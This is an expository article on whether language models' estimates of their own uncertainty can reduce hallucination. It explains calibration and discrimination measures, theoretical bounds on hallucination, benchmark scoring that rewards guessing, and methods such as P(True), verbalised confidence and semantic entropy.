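# Self-calibration in language models: can a model's estimate of its own uncertainty reduce hallucination?

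## What self-calibration is and how it is measured

Self-calibration means that a language model estimates how likely its answer is to be right and acts on that estimate. If the estimate is good enough, the model could avoid many hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. When the estimate is low, the model could decline to answer, word the answer as a guess, or run a search first.

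In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the day and month of first author Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call this a closed-book question because the model must answer from memory, without search or documents.

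The wrong dates follow from the way such a model works. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × …

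The software can pick the most likely token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, the same question asked three times can produce three different dates.

The probabilities come from training. Pretraining adjusts the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Post-training then reshapes its replies using human preferences and tasks that a computer can grade. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, pretraining text is not labeled true or false. Large networks stop making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. No pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, but a network that has not stored it can still write a well-formed date.

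### From a signal of doubt to an action

Still, the disagreement among the three dates suggests that none of them deserves much trust, because a model that had firmly stored the birthday would have given the same date each time.

Turning a sign like that into a better reply takes three steps. First, some signal in the network or its output must differ between likely successes and likely failures. Second, a procedure must turn that signal into a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that the answer is correct. The usual procedures read token probabilities, compare repeated answers, inspect the network's internal state or ask the model. Third, the model answers plainly if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise hedges ("possibly in June"), abstains ("I don't know") or searches.

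Any link can fail. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it on every attempt, leaving no disagreement to detect. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes this weakness in methods based on repeated answers. The later links can fail just as easily. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists what a model needs to follow a threshold written into its instructions. Abstention must be an available reply, and the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, have a usable estimate of that probability, and use that estimate. An instruction that merely mentions abstaining can make a model abstain more, even if the model makes no such estimate.

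Where the threshold should lie depends on what a mistake costs. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule that makes this exact. For a threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.5 a mistake costs as much as a correct answer earns; at 0.75 it costs three times as much, and at 0.9 nine times. The rule supplies an incentive only. A model with a poor estimate of p will still answer the wrong questions.

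*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, uses the term "Self-Calibration" more narrowly, for a technique in which the user gets an answer from the model, then sends back the question and answer and asks whether the answer is correct. This is one way to obtain a confidence estimate, and it covers only part of the chain.

Much of the hope for the wider idea goes back to two papers from 2022. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) started from the problem that people cannot tell when a model is being truthful, and reasoned that a reliable statement of confidence would let people know how far to trust each claim. Lin and colleagues thought this important for the models of the day, which often stated falsehoods, and for any model that makes statements nobody can yet check, such as economic forecasts or answers to open problems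 in science. They also cautioned that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person, with nothing inside it that corresponds to the doubt it expresses. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, who wanted to train honest AI systems, argued in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a system has to recognise what it does and does not know before it can report its confidence honestly.

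### Which errors are at issue

The wrong birthday is an error of memory, and nothing in the conversation could have corrected it. A model can also contradict a text that the user supplied, for example when its summary of a document includes a figure that the document does not. It can also reason badly, so that its steps contradict one another or its conclusion.

The literature has no settled names for these kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues call a falsehood about the world extrinsic and a contradiction of the prompt intrinsic. Their example of an intrinsic error comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which it answered with 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word is in the prompt, although one could equally call this a failure of counting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms factuality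 and faithfulness, and treats faulty logic as a faithfulness error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) separates reasoning errors from both and limits its argument to errors of memory.

The restriction is justified because closed-book questions isolate the case where, without a search, the model's own confidence is almost the only safeguard against error. A reader can check a summary against its source and a calculation against its steps, but a date given alone comes with nothing to check it against. Short factual questions of this kind are also a standard test for measures of confidence.

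Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged error is a hallucination, which directly affects the measured rate. OpenAI reserves "hallucination" for false answers given confidently, and Yona and colleagues likewise hold that a suitably hedged error is no longer a hallucination. Other evaluations count every wrong answer, hedged or not. So if a model starts putting "I think" in front of its mistakes, its hallucination rate falls under the first definition but doesn't change under the second.

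### The measures

Every measure uses a confidence pᵢ and a mark yᵢ for each answer i, where yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The marks themselves can be wrong. Exact matching against a list of accepted answers rejects correct answers missing from the list, so some researchers use a second language model as the grader. Moon compared a model grader and a rule-based grader with labels assigned blind on 240 randomly chosen replies. The model grader agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time and the rule-based grader 83.8%, and two of Moon's hypothesis tests gave different results depending on the grader.

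Calibration is agreement between confidence and success rate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can establish this for every possible value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and take the average gap, which they call the expected calibration error (ECE):

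ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the fraction of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is their mean confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration by this measure.

Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that the choice of bins affects ECE. In an extreme case, a model might give a confidence of 0.9 to fifty answers, of which 5 are right, and 0.1 to another fifty, of which 45 are right. The model is more confident in the answers it mostly gets wrong, but if all hundred go into a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5 and the ECE is zero. With two bins, one for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.8. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal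 numbers of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. The score rewards calibration, but it also rewards confidences close to 0 or 1 when they match the outcomes, so a model's score can improve even if its calibration does not.

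Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The common measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a simple meaning. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and write p⁺ and p⁻ for their confidences:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

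An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged but may ruin the calibration.

Two further measures describe what happens once a threshold is in place. If a model faces N questions, gets C right and E wrong, and abstains on the rest, then

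coverage = (C + E) / N

selective accuracy = C / (C + E)

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same two measures for image classifiers that could answer "don't know", but reported selective risk, the error rate E / (C + E), instead of selective accuracy. Neither measure means much alone, since a model that answers only the question it is surest of may well have a selective accuracy of 100%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore plotted risk against coverage for the whole range of thresholds.

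### Two calibrated models

Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 (90%) are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.3, and 15 (30%) are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated because the share of right answers at each confidence level equals that confidence. Suppose both models now abstain whenever their confidence is below 0.5.

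| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Selective accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| Correct answers given | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong answers given | 40 | 5 |

Model B's AUROC compares the confidence of each correct answer with that of each wrong one. Its 60 correct and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two are tied in 750. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. Every pair in Model A is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5.

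The threshold has no effect on A, and raising it above 0.6 would remove all 60 correct answers along with the 40 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use the same constant confidence of 0.6 to show that a perfectly calibrated model can fail completely to discriminate between correct and wrong answers. For B, the threshold removes 35 of 40 errors but also 15 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake is. Under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, with τ = 0.5, B averages 0.20 points per question and A averages 0.10. With τ = 0.75, A scores best by abstaining on every question, which gives it zero, while B still averages 0.075.

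Calibration is still needed to put the threshold in the right place. If B reported 0.99 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, the order would be unchanged and the AUROC would still be 0.81, but the ECE would rise to about 0.2 and every answer, including the wrong ones, would clear the threshold of 0.5. This is fairly easy to fix. Guo and colleagues describe several methods that use a set of graded answers to fit a curve from raw confidence to observed success rate, and such a curve would bring B's numbers back to 0.9 and 0.3. It couldn't help A, which always reports 0.6, because it would give every answer the same new value.

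## Why a calibrated model can still state falsehoods, and when abstaining avoids it

A model can have no information about a person's birthday and still be perfectly calibrated about it. If it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365, it is calibrated because 1 in 365 such guesses is correct. But if the software samples one of those dates and presents it as the answer, the answer will be false 364 times out of 365.

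*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) formalizes this observation as a theorem about pretraining. A model that predicts text well must also make up certain kinds of facts, and one can estimate how often by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala call a text generator calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with any given probability z also appear in real text with probability z, on average. The usual definition instead compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

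Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday. Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, come up many times, but 200 of the statements give a birthday that appears only once. To estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be one the training text lacks, we can hide one of the 1,000 statements at random and look for the same fact among the other 999. The search fails exactly when the hidden statement is one of the 200, so the estimate is 20%. This method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of a sample made up of items seen once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new.

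If a model's output matches real text, about 20% of its birthday statements must therefore be about people whose birthdays are missing from its training data. Nothing in that data distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones, so nearly all of these statements are false. The model could avoid the errors by repeating only the birthdays in its training data, but those birthdays would then appear more often in its output than in real text, and it would no longer be calibrated.

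The formal version holds for at least 99% of possible training sets of n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each document states at most one fact, and that the documents are drawn independently from a source that doesn't change. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so the training text contains no evidence about which unseen statements are true.

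The third term can make the guarantee empty. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so for birthdays the term is 300/364, or about 0.82. The guarantee is useful only where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should get about half of its lunch statements wrong.

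*Innovation* (2026) describes a similar limit. One version of the bound, which makes a weaker assumption about the unseen facts, becomes vacuous once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the ratio of unseen statements to true ones. The stronger assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected probability avoids this problem.

The theorem also leaves many errors unexplained. There is no statistical reason for a model to get a sum wrong, because it can learn the rules of arithmetic. There is also no statistical reason for it to invent references, a notorious failing of early chatbots, because a real article usually appears in many places, such as its author's CV and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references have other causes, such as the network's limited capacity.

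### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to errors of every kind. They linked writing to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. Then build a test. Half of its items come from the training text, which again contains no errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. Let err_J be the share of test items that this judge gets wrong, and err the share of errors in the text that the model generates. Then

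err ≥ 2 × err_J − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from considering the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any error the judge accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that error's share of the test.

The judge may also reject a valid statement. Suppose 20% of the training text consists of statements at or below the threshold. These make up 10% of the test, and the judge rejects them all. About 20% of the text a calibrated model generates will also consist of statements at or below the threshold. Very little of that can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid statements and each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so misjudging 10% of the test again corresponds to errors in about 20% of generated text.

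The term δ is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of generated text above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining because, if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training optimizes for such improvements. A small δ is a weaker requirement than a small expected calibration error because it concerns only one threshold.

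Now return to the birthdays. No judge can beat a coin toss on dates that follow no pattern and that it has never seen. If such dates account for 20% of the material, the judge gets about 10% of the test wrong and the model errs about 20% of the time, as in the earlier theorem. The new version also covers questions put to the model and "I don't know" as a reply. With 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

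Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the training data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term is about 0.005, compared with 0.82 in the older bound. With s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the model's error rate on birthday questions must be at least 18% minus δ.

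This too assumes idealised conditions, in which the correct answers are random and independent of one another, each has only one possible wording, and users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when these conditions fail.

A judge might fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. One is that the model is too simple for its task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so after "was completely out of" they could not determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. They would be wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two cases. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are probably a failure of this sort, since DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells out the word and counts correctly. Other questions, such as what an encrypted message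 contains, would take too much computation to answer in practice.

### Where "I don't know" fits in

A calibrated model abstains only as often as its training text does, so it can't avoid the bound by abstaining, even though the bound treats "I don't know" as a valid reply. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate comes close to the minimum. It recalls every birthday it has seen. For all others, it abstains at the rate in the training data and otherwise picks a date at random. The abstention rate may be very low, since people who don't know a birthday seldom say so in writing.

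So the calibration that forces these errors is fidelity to the training text. Self-calibration instead requires low confidence in the guessed date and a rule that turns low confidence into an abstention. A model following this rule would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Its δ would be large, and the bound would then allow an error rate of zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. Kalai and Vempala had also warned that their theorem doesn't prove hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while making the model somewhat less calibrated.

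### How marking rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

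p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the expected score for abstaining is 0. A guess therefore never does worse, and it does better whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. Model B, from the comparison of two calibrated models above, would score 45 out of 100 if it abstained on the questions it doubted and 60 if it answered them all, although its wrong answers would rise from 5 to 40.

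Kalai and colleagues propose changing this by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, for some threshold t. This is the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues with every score divided by 1 − t. The expected score for answering is therefore (p − t)/(1 − t), and answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and restores right-or-wrong marking.

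| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | If p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2p − 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4p − 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10p − 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should thus answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

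The American SAT once penalised wrong answers, as have some Indian entrance examinations. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. If the threshold is not stated, a model that abstains often will score better than one that rarely abstains under some penalties and worse under others. If it is stated, the best policy under every penalty is to answer when the chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. They call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The second proposal is to use this marking scheme in the tests that developers already care about, since one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence compared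 with them.

If a perfectly calibrated model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold t, its error rate among those answers will be below 1 − t. At t = 0.9, up to a tenth of its answers will still be wrong. The error rate reaches zero only if the model abstains whenever it is less than certain. The summary of a December 2025 talk by Santosh Vempala, a co-author of Kalai's, therefore claims too much when it presents the proposal of Kalai and colleagues as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

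### What the leading tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong marking is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

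Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Besides SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, these were GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH (competition mathematics), BBH and MuSR (mostly reasoning), and IFEval (following instructions). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there an abstention may score lower than a flawed answer, because a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

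Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to its main score, but Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly, with zero confidence in each answer, would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey is good evidence of how these tests were scored in mid-2025, but it covers only the best-known ones. The wider HELM collection, for instance, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Abstention is also barely relevant to some of the nine tests. For example, a model told to write a summary without commas has no fact to be unsure about.

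The further claim that this marking is why hallucination persists after post-training is an inference. It is plausible, since developers publish these scores and compete on them, but Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the marking changes a model's behaviour. They acknowledge several limits to their scheme. The ideal penalty for an error depends on the harm it does, which varies with the use and the user, so any stated threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and the many ways of hedging. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess can still earn marks when the search finds nothing.

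### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Several theorists have made the stronger claim that no method can eliminate hallucination. If they are right in the sense that the titles of their papers suggest, abstention cannot eliminate it either.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ to be different from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ to be different from h₁'s, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many. They conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, so methods in which a model checks its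 own work can never eliminate the problem.

The proof is sound, but the prover constructs its ground truth to contradict the models. Real birthdays don't depend on what models say, and a table of everyone's birthday would answer every birthday question correctly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach. They also say it doesn't apply to a model that receives information about the truth from other sources, such as a database.

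A model can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The formal definition by Xu and colleagues gives each question a single correct output and counts anything else as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know." In their discussion, however, they allow a model to refuse any number of questions, and a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their result then applies to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. It shows that each such model would be wrong in some possible world, though not necessarily the actual one.

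*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem but plays down its importance. It allows a question to have several acceptable answers, and proves that there is a single standard of acceptability under which every model fails on infinitely many inputs. This includes a model that always replies "I don't know", so that reply must be unacceptable under the standard for infinitely many inputs. But an infinite set of inputs can still be rare. If all the failures fell on questions longer than anyone will ever type, no user would see them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore goes too far when it states that a similar construction makes hallucination pervasive, because the construction doesn't show how often people will meet the failures.

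*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem and problems that no computer program can solve in every case to argue that every stage, from collecting training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination. It also argues that no change of architecture or fact-checking can remove this probability. According to the summary of this argument in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a model can't verify its replies because its training data are incomplete, and detecting its own hallucinations is as hard as the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop).

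However, the conclusion that a model has a non-zero probability of hallucinating is weak. Kalai and Vempala observe that any model that gives every string of text some probability will hallucinate with some probability, and that the size of that probability is what matters. The halting problem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no in every case, but it doesn't rule out one that can also answer "unsure", which is all an abstaining model needs.

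*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) bears more directly on abstention, because it shows that avoiding false statements can mean being unable to produce some true ones. In the paper, a learner sees more and more true statements from an unknown set and must produce new ones. As the training data grow, the learner should produce no false statements and be able to produce every true statement it hasn't yet seen, a property the paper calls breadth. For most collections of possible sets, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can meet both requirements. The standard is strict, since a model fails if it could produce even one false statement, however improbable.

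Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that a learner without the demand for breadth, which need not cover every true statement, can eventually produce only true ones, for any countable collection of possible sets. Kalavasis and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. They also show that a learner can achieve breadth and still avoid false statements if it sees false statements labelled as false. Ordinary pretraining text has no such labels, but feedback during post-training can supply them.

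Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to claims, including one by Xu and colleagues, that hallucination is inevitable. Their system combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It answers questions in the database and well-formed calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would be a very limited assistant. It also needs no estimate of its own uncertainty, because its database and calculator determine which questions it answers. A general-purpose model has no such fixed limits, so it has to decline questions based on its confidence.

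## Ways of reading a model's confidence

The four main ways to estimate a model's confidence in an answer, apart from training classifiers on its hidden states, use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's evaluation of whether the answer is true, a confidence level it outputs, or the agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer, so a confidence based on them costs nothing extra. The simplest score is their product. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

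confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. A single very unlikely token lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average.

Both numbers measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the answer is to be right. "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are equally correct, but the model's probability is split between them. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by listing the possible answers in the prompt and having the model reply with a letter. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), mostly without post-training. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions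 invite popular misconceptions.

The result depended on having concrete options to compare, which ordinary questions don't provide. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Another practical obstacle is that the developers of closed models often withhold token probabilities.

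### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues next had models judge their own answers, as in the prompting technique Self-Calibration. They asked the model whether its answer was (A) true or (B) false and read the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). This takes a second pass through the network and still requires token probabilities, but different wordings of the same answer no longer split the probability, because the model chooses between only two replies.

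The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged options that people had written, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. Its own answers were harder to judge, probably in part because a model's mistakes are, by construction, answers it rates as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated, although it did separate right answers from wrong ones. Twenty worked examples mainly improved the calibration. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

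P(True) improved again when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. This helped a lot with trivia, arithmetic and filling in a missing word, but less with programs and maths word problems, where the answers are long. Larger models were generally better at judging their answers, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

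In more recent tests on small models, P(True) was also better calibrated than the probability of the answer itself, though not always by much. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that using P(True) lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Phi-2 from 0.13 to between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the error fell only from 0.38 to between 0.32 and 0.34.

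The second pass can require little computation. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) added the true-or-false question to the end of the model's original response, so the software could reuse its earlier computation. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88%, while calibration stayed similar.

#### Estimating before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also wanted an estimate that a model could make before it answered, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to the network and trained the whole network to predict its own success rate. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, they included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" in the training data.

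The table shows how well the largest model's P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest, measured by AUROC. One version was trained only on trivia, and the other on the first four kinds of task.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
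| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to other tasks, but its calibration there was often poor, and its estimates were mostly too low. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, although the training questions had come without documents.

A high P(IK) might reflect how easy the question is for anyone, rather than what the model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability and different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The researcher Owain Evans also pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick a number at random and be right about three quarters of the time.

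### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. The probability it writes is its verbalised confidence. This method uses a few extra tokens and works through any chat interface.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2, with questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA. They suspected that post-training on human preferences had made the models' probabilities overconfident. Because most of these models didn't reveal token probabilities, the baseline was sampled agreement: the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. These are the ECE figures for GPT-4:

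| Questions | Sampled agreement | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

When the model gave four guesses, its answer was the one it rated most probable. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

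The improvement was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage. This area is larger when a model's most confident answers are right. On trivia, a single stated probability lowered it from 0.950 to 0.937 for GPT-4, from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama 2, even though the ECE improved for all three. A stated number can be closer to the average success rate and still be a worse guide to which answers the model should withhold.

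A model can also express its confidence with a phrase, such as "almost certain" or "likely". Tian and colleagues converted these phrases to numbers using either a survey of how 123 people interpreted them or the model's measured accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.241 with the survey and 0.082 with the measured accuracies. Much of the error therefore came from converting the phrases to numbers. However, the second method needs graded questions.

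When models state their confidence as a number, they usually err by overstating it. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Miao Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of prompting for confidence and found that most of the stated values lay between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. People use percentages in much the same way, which fits the warning from Lin and colleagues that a model may merely be imitating people.

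### Agreement and semantic entropy

Sampled agreement estimates confidence from how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, rather than from the confidence it reports. The method works without token probabilities but needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Exact matching would count "Vienna" and "Vienna, Austria" as different answers.

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed a solution called semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of answers. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. The procedure samples several answers and groups them using a second language model, which checks whether one answer implies another. Two answers belong in the same group only if each implies the other. "Vienna" and "Austria" would go into separate groups, for example, because "Vienna" implies "Austria" but not the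 reverse.

Suppose we ask a model ten times where the physicist Lise Meitner was born, and get these answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | "Vienna" (three times), "Vienna, Austria", "She was born in Vienna", "It was Vienna" | 0.6 |
| Berlin | "Berlin" (twice), "In Berlin" | 0.3 |
| Stockholm | "Stockholm" | 0.1 |

If P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

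= −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)

= 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning. Counting the seven wordings separately instead of grouping them by meaning would give 1.83 and make the model look far less certain than it is. When token probabilities are available, we can compute P(c) from the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of from counts.

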